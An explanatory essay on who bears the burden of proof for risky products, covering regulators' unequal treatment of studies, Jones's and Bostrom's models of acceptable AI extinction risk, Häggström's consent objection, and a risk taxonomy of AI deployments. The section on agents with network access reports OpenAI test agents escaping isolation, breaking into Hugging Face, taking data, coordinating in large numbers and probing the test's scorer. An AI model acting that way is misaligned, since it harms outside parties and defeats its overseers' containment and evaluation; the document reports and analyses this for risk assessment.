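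The maize produces a toxin that kills insect pests, and the dispute was about whether the toxin also harms lacewings, which eat pests. In early tests, lacewing larvae were fed moth eggs coated with the toxin and showed no harm. But the larvae pierce eggs and suck out the contents, so they may have swallowed hardly any of the toxin. When researchers instead fed them caterpillars raised on the maize, more of the larvae died. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States called the new experiments unrealistic and kept relying on the old ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency's own scientific advisers complained that the agency had judged the new work by standards it hadn't applied to other studies.

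For the other two products, it is possible to count the decisions.

| Assessment | Studies finding no harm: share discounted | Studies finding possible harm: share discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, European Food Safety Authority (2013), as critics counted | 19 of 81 (23%) | 73 of 73 (100%) |
| The same assessment, as the authority's staff counted | 27 of 78 (35%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Glyphosate and genetic damage, German risk assessment institute (2013) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 48 of 49 (98%) |

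The two counts for aspartame would support very different conclusions. On the authority's figures, there is hardly any bias. Its critics published a list of every study with a reason for each classification, and van Zwanenberg and his co-authors report that the authority's staff had still not published theirs by 2025, so the critics' count is easier to check. However, one of those critics, Erik Millstone, is also an author of the 2025 paper, so the paper isn't an independent verdict.

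A regulator that accepts more of the studies finding no harm isn't necessarily biased, because the studies that found harm might have been worse. When a German institute assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, companies had commissioned most of the reassuring studies, and university researchers and others had published nearly all the worrying ones. Doubts about published research alone wouldn't explain the institute's choices, because it accepted all 16 of the published studies that found no genetic damage and none of the 48 that found some. It had also copied much of its assessment from documents supplied by Monsanto, which sold glyphosate.

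Van Zwanenberg and colleagues distinguish two ways officials can treat evidence unequally. Looking for flaws only in unwelcome studies is bad science, whichever result is unwelcome. But requiring stronger evidence for one conclusion than for the other can be legitimate if officials do it openly and give reasons. For example, drug regulators may restrict a medicine after a single good study finds a serious side effect, but they want several large trials before they call it safe.

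The paper covers four cases, all about food and farming, which its authors chose partly because they already knew them. It doesn't claim that the cases represent regulation in general or that it has shown the products to be harmful. It offers its explanations as hypotheses, including that overworked officials rely on companies' summaries and that agencies are reluctant to admit past mistakes.

If they are right about even some of these cases, the law is an unreliable guide to who carries the burden of proof. Pesticide companies formally have to provide evidence of safety, but the critics carry the burden in practice when officials accept reassuring studies without comment and find a reason to discount almost every worrying one.

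This finding is compatible with the Hoover Institution's complaint about the FDA. If a new drug paralyses a patient within weeks, the injury is easy to trace to the official who approved it. A cancer that appears thirty years after someone ate treated potatoes is almost impossible to trace to anyone, but the company that loses a profitable fungicide will complain at once. Officials who mainly want to avoid blame could therefore be too strict about drugs and too lenient about pesticides. If that explanation is right, they would be most lenient about harms that are slow, widespread and hard to trace.

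## Calculations that weigh AI's gains against extinction

The record of past technologies can't show how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction. Several writers have instead estimated how high that risk could be before it outweighed AI's gains. These break-even probabilities range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because the writers make different assumptions about what people would gain.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

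In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal the following year, Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. American incomes have grown by only about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

In his first model, a planner decides how many years to run the AI. Let $g$ be the growth rate, $\delta$ the risk of extinction from each year of use, and $v(c)$ the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, $c$. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

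$$\delta\,v(c)\le g.$$

Extinction would take away every future year, and growth would raise consumption in every future year, so the number of future years cancels out. For an average American, $v$ is about 6. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of use is equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so the planner should never switch it on.

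As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner should stop when $v$ reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, $v$ reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

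Jones says that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. His second model doesn't need them, because it asks for the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. The planner should use the AI if

$$U(g_0,m_0)<(1-\delta)\,U(g_{AI},m_{AI}),$$

where $U$ is the total value of the future, $m$ is the share of people who die each year, and $\delta$ is now the one-off risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

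The case of γ = 2 is short enough to work through. Give death a utility of 0 and an average American's year a utility of 6. The ceiling on a year's utility is then 7, however rich people become. The planner discounts future years at 2%, which combines the 1% death rate with a net 1% for impatience and births. A future spent entirely at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Real consumption falls short of that, by less each year as people get richer:

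$$U(\text{no AI})=350-\frac{1}{0.02+0.02}=325,$$

$$U(\text{AI})=350-\frac{1}{0.02+0.10}\approx 341.7.$$

The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

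Infinite consumption hardly raises the cutoff when γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, it raises the value of the future to 350, but ordinary growth already raises it to 325, which is 93% of that. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it's a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility (γ = 1) for gains this large.

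### Why longer lives raise the cutoff

If the AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200 and the planner's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The ceiling on the value of the future then rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or about 467. With 10% growth, the future is worth 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29.0%.

Almost all of that comes from the extra years of life. By the same calculation, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a 25.8% risk of extinction. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of living longer. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gives the intuition that people need more years to enjoy what they already have more than they need a fourth flat-screen television.

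This result assumes that AI causes the whole fall in mortality. If ordinary medicine would have cut the death rate to 0.75% anyway, the cutoff with γ = 2 drops from 29.0% to 18.5%. If medicine would have halved the death rate without AI, the cutoff is 4.3%, slightly lower than in the case where nobody lives longer. The large cutoffs therefore depend on AI being the only way, or at least by far the fastest way, to get much longer lives.

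Giving the distant future more weight can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting. Jones lowered the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points in the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rose from 30.4% to 91.2%. The planner's total discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of benefits is worth eleven times as much with AI. Part of this difference comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But even if the same number of people are born each year, he finds that doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

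Jones's planner is indifferent between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs. He also leaves out the planner's options of spending money to reduce the risk and delaying use of the AI until the risk is lower.

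### Pausing first

In 2024, Tom Houlden extended Jones's first model to include pauses (cited in Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Houlden also let consumption keep growing by 2% a year after the planner switches the AI off. With near-logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly extinction risk, that growth cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people would keep getting richer without the AI.

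He then tested a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only when utility was close to logarithmic and either the planner discounted the future very little or the pause achieved the larger reduction. A more risk-averse planner gains less from a pause, partly because such a planner runs the AI for only a few years, so a slightly lower yearly risk has little benefit.

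Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but a coding error made his program return suboptimal solutions. He corrected it in August 2025, and the new code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. His results all depend on how fast safety improves during a pause, which nobody has measured.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever the planner thinks, and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

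The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main example | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
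|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| People can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, these figures give no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and almost always zero in the rest.

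People should spend nothing on reducing the risk when it is small and money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximation multiplies the length of the period in years by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and by the value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. In the main example, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing.

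Jones had no data on how effective the spending would be, and his averages depend on the ranges he chose. The claim that current spending is too low is more secure than any of his percentages. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Someone can accept this and still think AI is worth developing, since a risk below the break-even probability may still be worth spending a lot of money to reduce.

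### Surgery or Russian roulette

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Critics often say that racing to build it is like playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes, and about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient might die during surgery, but will eventually die of the disease without it.

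His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is $x$, launching raises life expectancy if

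$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400>40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97%. The break-even formula gives the same result, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

If success would raise remaining life only from 40 years to 60, a gain of 20 years, the cutoff falls to 20/60, or 33%. That is still a high risk, but the difference between 33% and 97% depends entirely on how effective future medicine is assumed to be.

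The 97% figure also depends on counting a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% in later models. Applying it to this choice lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. But the adjustment he takes from health economics is mild, lowering the cutoff only to 93% for lifespans of exactly 40 and 1,400 years without discounting.

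He has since told critics that he doesn't mean a 97% risk is acceptable. The figure is only the level below which launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out much that matters. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method. Bostrom also asks when to launch AI if safety research steadily reduces the risk. This is a question about option value, except that people die during the delay.

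Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). Let $r$ be the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as that risk has fallen to

$$P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

During each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research improves the odds enough to make up for those deaths. The table applies the formula without discounting.

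| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the optimal wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so the optimal choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone. Few people would accept that choice, which depends heavily on counting only expected years of life.

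If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the planner should wait longer. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year, the wait would grow from 9 years to 15, by which time the risk would be 10% instead of 19%. A 3% discount rate would lengthen the wait only from 9 years to 11.

Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then test that system and use it in the research. Progress would slow later, once the easier problems were solved. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

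The plan requires that developers can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says that the leading companies are only months apart, which leaves little room for one of them to pause alone. He also warns that a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move the work to secret military programmes, or become permanent. These are serious problems for any proposed pause, but competition between companies is an equally serious problem for his own plan.

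### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump across an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

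Häggström doesn't think medical consent transfers easily to a whole society. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but without vetoes, some people face risks they never accepted. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 essay about Bostrom's paper, proposes at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

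This objection doesn't depend on the size of the cutoff. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably help, and people may likewise refuse a launch even if it would raise everyone's life expectancy. Bostrom's own analysis makes the problem harder to avoid, because he finds that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. No single date is best for everyone, so someone has to decide whose interests prevail.

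Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also offers none showing that people want to maximise their expected years of life.

Agreeing to one launch would not mean agreeing to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

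### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculations count only people who are now alive. Häggström finds this surprising, because Bostrom's earlier work helped to persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. The restriction makes a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 more generations will follow if humanity survives, each as large as today's population and living for 80 years. Extinction would then cost 80,040 years of life for every person now alive, instead of 40. If success still gains 1,360 years, the cutoff falls from 97% to

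$$\frac{1{,}360}{1{,}360+80{,}040}\approx 1.7\%.$$

If superintelligence would also give each of those later people 1,400 years, the cutoff rises again, to about 94%. This resembles Jones's result with a low discount rate and has the same weakness, because it compares launching now with never launching. Future people could get nearly all the same benefits from a later launch. If waiting fifty years reduced the risk from 10% to 1%, it would save 0.09 × 1,000 × 1,400 = 126,000 expected years of future life for each person now alive. That person would lose at most about 1,400 years by waiting. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best from this point of view, which he explored in a 2003 paper.

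In his paper, Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents'. That leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born. In answer to other critics, he has said he doesn't endorse the restriction to existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. He has also argued that governments mostly act for their current citizens. That seems true of most budgets, but a government that neglects the far future can still care whether humanity survives.

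Another critic cited a footnote in the paper where Bostrom writes that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the critic argued, the simplest model would equally favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, yet it is better for future generations than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

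### What experts think the risk is

A cutoff is useful only if there is an estimate of the actual risk to compare it with. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Jones reports that the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

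The questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which people might survive. The median answer was 5% when researchers considered any way AI might cause this, but 10% when the question specified that the cause was a human failure to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers are probably rough impressions.

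In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about extinction, which it defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. That record comes mostly from short-term questions, so it is limited evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by 2100. Both surveys are also several years old, and AI has advanced a lot since.

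The next table lists the main cutoffs in order. The rows on growth come from Jones's model, and the rows on remaining life come from Bostrom's.

| Assumed benefit of AI | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29.0% |
| Remaining life rises from 40 years to 60 | 33% |
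| 10% growth, near-logarithmic utility | 35% |
| Remaining life rises from 40 years to 1,400, with 3% discounting | 44% |
| The same, without discounting | 97% |

The superforecasters' median is below every cutoff, and the researchers' 10% is above the first three. Whether the 3% and 5% estimates are below the cutoff can depend on γ, but only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, the choice of γ hardly matters, because all four medians are well below the cutoff.

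Even then, the comparison doesn't justify launching at once. The researchers estimated the risk from AI as they expect people to develop it, presumably with some precautions, and an immediate launch could be much more dangerous. The cutoffs in the table also ignore future generations and the option of waiting.

Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether to take it. With γ = 2, someone who thinks only AI can halve the death rate should accept a risk of up to 29%, while someone who expects ordinary medicine to halve it anyway should refuse anything above 4.3%. Because they disagree about medicine, a better estimate of AI's danger would resolve their disagreement only if it put the risk below 4.3% or above 29%.

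## Which AI deployments the argument reaches

Most uses of AI carry no plausible risk of extinction, so the cutoffs that Jones and Bostrom calculated have no bearing on them. A hospital that buys note-taking software and a company that lets AI design its own successor are both deploying AI, but the argument against presuming net benefit applies to them very differently. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

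1. Is the worst case bounded? If the largest possible loss is only a few times the gain, everyday evidence may be enough.
2. Can people withdraw the system? If withdrawing it stops the harm, they can correct a mistaken approval.
3. Do failures occur together? People who use the same model also share its faults.
4. Can harm spread beyond the user? Outsiders may then bear losses they never agreed to risk.
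5. Can people learn the risk before exposure? If a safe test can reveal it, nobody needs to presume anything.

The argument applies in full when the worst case is enormous, withdrawing the system wouldn't stop it, and no test can show in advance that it is unlikely enough. Shared failures and spreading harm matter mainly because they make the worst case larger, since one bad answer rarely does enormous damage. The argument doesn't fully apply to a published model that only writes limericks, because its worst case is small even though nobody can recall it.

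*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly sorts risks along seven dimensions, including whether harm follows a direct path or builds through feedback, and whether it reaches people outside the activity. Assigning these labels still requires judgement. Chin classes AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a risk that harms only the people directly involved, which seems wrong for a weapon that spreads a contagious disease.

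| Deployment | Worst case bounded? | Can people withdraw it? | Do failures occur together? | Can harm spread beyond the user? | Can people learn the risk first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking assistant in one hospital | Yes | Yes | Only within the hospital | To its patients | Yes |
| One screening model for many employers | Yes | Yes | Yes | To applicants | Mostly |
| Published model weights | Depends on the model's abilities | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
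| Agents with network access | Depends on what they can reach | Usually, if someone notices in time | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI that automates AI research | Nobody has shown that it is | Uncertain | Yes, if new models inherit faults | Yes | Partly |

### A note-taking assistant in one hospital

Suppose a hospital's doctors write 500,000 notes a year. An AI assistant that drafts them saves time worth $1.6 million a year, net of the licence fee. One note in 100,000 contains a mistake that seriously harms a patient, and the hospital values each such harm at $200,000. The mistakes cost $1 million a year, so the assistant is worth having unless the rate of harmful mistakes rises above one in 62,500.

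Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for an AI assistant that drafts patients' notes. Each mistake affects one patient, staff can switch the assistant off, and the hospital can compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations before relying on it. A mistake in the notes can be fatal, but so can a fault in much of what a hospital buys.

The answers change if 5,000 such hospitals use the same assistant. An update that drops allergies from 1% of notes would affect about 14 notes a day in one hospital and about 68,000 a day across all of them. The supplier can still withdraw the update, so cost-benefit analysis still works, but it has to include the risk of the same failure occurring in every hospital at once. Under that analysis, the best option would probably be to send each update to a few hospitals first.

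### One screening model for many employers

Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. A suitable applicant who applies to all ten will receive an average of three wrongful rejections, whether the employers use ten separate models or share one. But the proportion of suitable applicants rejected by all ten is only about 6 in a million if the separate models make independent mistakes, compared with 30% if the employers share a model that judges an applicant the same way each time.

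This is the correlated failure described earlier, with job applicants in place of hospital record systems. The harm is convex because a rejection does more damage to someone with no other offer than to someone with seven. A pilot at one employer would not reveal this harm, since the rejection rate there is 30% whether or not rejections are correlated across employers.

Buying models from different suppliers may do less to prevent shared mistakes than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

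A shared blind spot is enough to make many more suitable applicants fail everywhere. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of suitable applicants, and each of the ten models rejects 90% of that group and 15% of the rest. The average rejection rate is still 30%, but about 7% of suitable applicants are now rejected by all ten models, more than 10,000 times as many as with independent mistakes.

Employers who share a hiring algorithm might also make worse hires overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. With separate methods, one employer may spot a good applicant whom another has overlooked.

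Still, the argument against presuming benefit applies to this case only in part. Being shut out of work for a year is a serious loss that nobody can fully repair, but employers can stop using the model and reconsider the people it rejected. They can also check for the problem beforehand by running old applications through several employers' systems. A shared model has one advantage, since an auditor who finds its blind spot can fix it for everyone at once. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore enough if the analyst counts the people rejected by every employer as well as the average number of mistakes.

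### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the weights but can't delete other people's copies.

Publishing a model lets hospitals run it without sending patients' records to another company, lets researchers examine how it works, and spares small firms from depending on a supplier that might raise prices or close. For most models the worst case is modest, so these benefits can justify publishing even though nobody can reverse the decision. The decision should depend on whether the model can help someone do enormous damage.

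A developer who is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access. This gives up some of the benefits of publishing, but the developer can still publish the weights later. Publishing adds little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable model, so most of the responsibility falls on whoever first publishes a model with a dangerous ability.

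### Reading a trial that found no significant difference

One of the main reasons to hesitate over publishing a model's weights is the fear that AI will help untrained people do dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for a series of tasks that together represented a complex laboratory procedure.

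The main outcome was completing the core of the procedure, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. That is about four people compared with five, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

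The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the rate of completion. The result is good evidence against a tenfold effect in that setting, but weak evidence against a twofold one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the feared loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrained people already have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 100,000 units, which is an expected loss of 10 units a year. Also suppose that publishing a model would bring 3 units of benefit a year and multiply that chance by the same factor by which it multiplied success in the trial.

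| Effect of AI on success | Extra expected loss | Net value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (bottom of the interval) | −2.6 | +5.6 |
| No effect | 0 | +3 |
| 1.4 times (central estimate) | 4 | −1 |
| 2.62 times (top of the interval) | 16.2 | −13.2 |

The developer would publish if it treated the result as zero, but not if it used the central estimate. It should average over all the plausible effects. That average is roughly 1.5, slightly above the central estimate, because the interval extends further upwards than downwards. If the possible loss were 1,000 units instead of 100,000, the developer should publish under any of these approaches.

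The step from laboratory tasks to a catastrophe is the weakest part of this calculation. Anyone planning an attack would face obstacles the trial didn't include, so the effect on the danger could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because the trial ran from June to August 2025 and models have improved greatly since. A null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, and people may later find better ways to use weights that have already been published.

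### Agents with network access

An AI agent carries out tasks, for example by running programs or sending messages, with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, using weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took a limited amount of private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

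METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

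The failures were far from independent. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An assessor who treated the agents as 1,200 separate risks would have missed this common cause and the possibility that the agents might communicate. The harm also spread to a company that had no part in the test.

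Testing can reveal this kind of risk before anyone else is exposed to it, but only if people act on the results and the test itself is well contained. An internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The staff who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what those signs meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. It later found that monitoring of the kind it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

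The incident is much weaker evidence about irreversible harm. Nobody can take back copied data, but OpenAI's account describes no other damage beyond repair. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish four steps: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. They argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. The July incident is evidence for the first three, on a small scale. It doesn't show whether recovery from a larger attack would be possible, or how bad the worst attack could be.

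The independent evidence has gaps too. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. The team also had to use AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and it said these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround its public product. This is reassuring for anyone using a single agent, but the total number of cases also depends on how many agents there are. If the rate fell from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, 10 million runs would still produce a thousand cases.

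Detection seems to have improved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that another OpenAI agent reached the internet during training on 20 September. This time monitoring alerted staff within 15 minutes, but they took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. OpenAI's August rule for its most severe alerts was to pause within 30 minutes unless staff could show that the alarm was false, so either this alert was ranked as less severe or the response was slower than the rule allowed.

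A company can often change whether the argument applies to its own agents by changing what they can access. An agent that can only read one employee's calendar has a bounded worst case, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. If the company also gives the agent passwords, the ability to run programs and an open internet connection, the company has to show how much harm the agent could do.

### AI that automates AI research

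If AI systems design and train better AI systems, each generation can speed up the development of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said a fully autonomous version was not happening yet, and that nobody should pursue one without preserving meaningful human control.

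The argument applies most fully to AI models that build their own successors. The worst case includes the extinction scenarios that economists have tried to weigh against AI's gains, and nobody has shown that the worst case is less severe. A developer can switch off one model, but that may not help if the model has already passed a hidden fault to its successors. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that all later generations inherit. The tenth generation then has about an 18% chance of carrying such a fault. If testers catch half of these faults before each model starts work on the next, the chance falls to about 10%.

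That is a reason to wait between generations of models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that safety work is exempt and that the company decides what counts as safety work. The wait is also useful only if testers can find the faults in that time, and nobody knows how many they would miss.

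A cost-benefit analysis of automated research should include the very large benefits it could bring, such as better medicine and better ways to make AI safe. An AI that tidies code for a research team is much less dangerous than one that chooses the next model's design and training. The analysis can cover assistance such as tidying code while people still check the results, but it becomes unreliable when the work moves faster than anyone can check it.

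### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof in AI has been moving towards developers, but mostly because they have chosen to accept it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development. OpenAI mainly judges for itself whether it has done so. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

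Voluntary commitments can also change. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had placed the burden of proof on Anthropic whatever other companies did, but that burden now depends on how far ahead of them it is.

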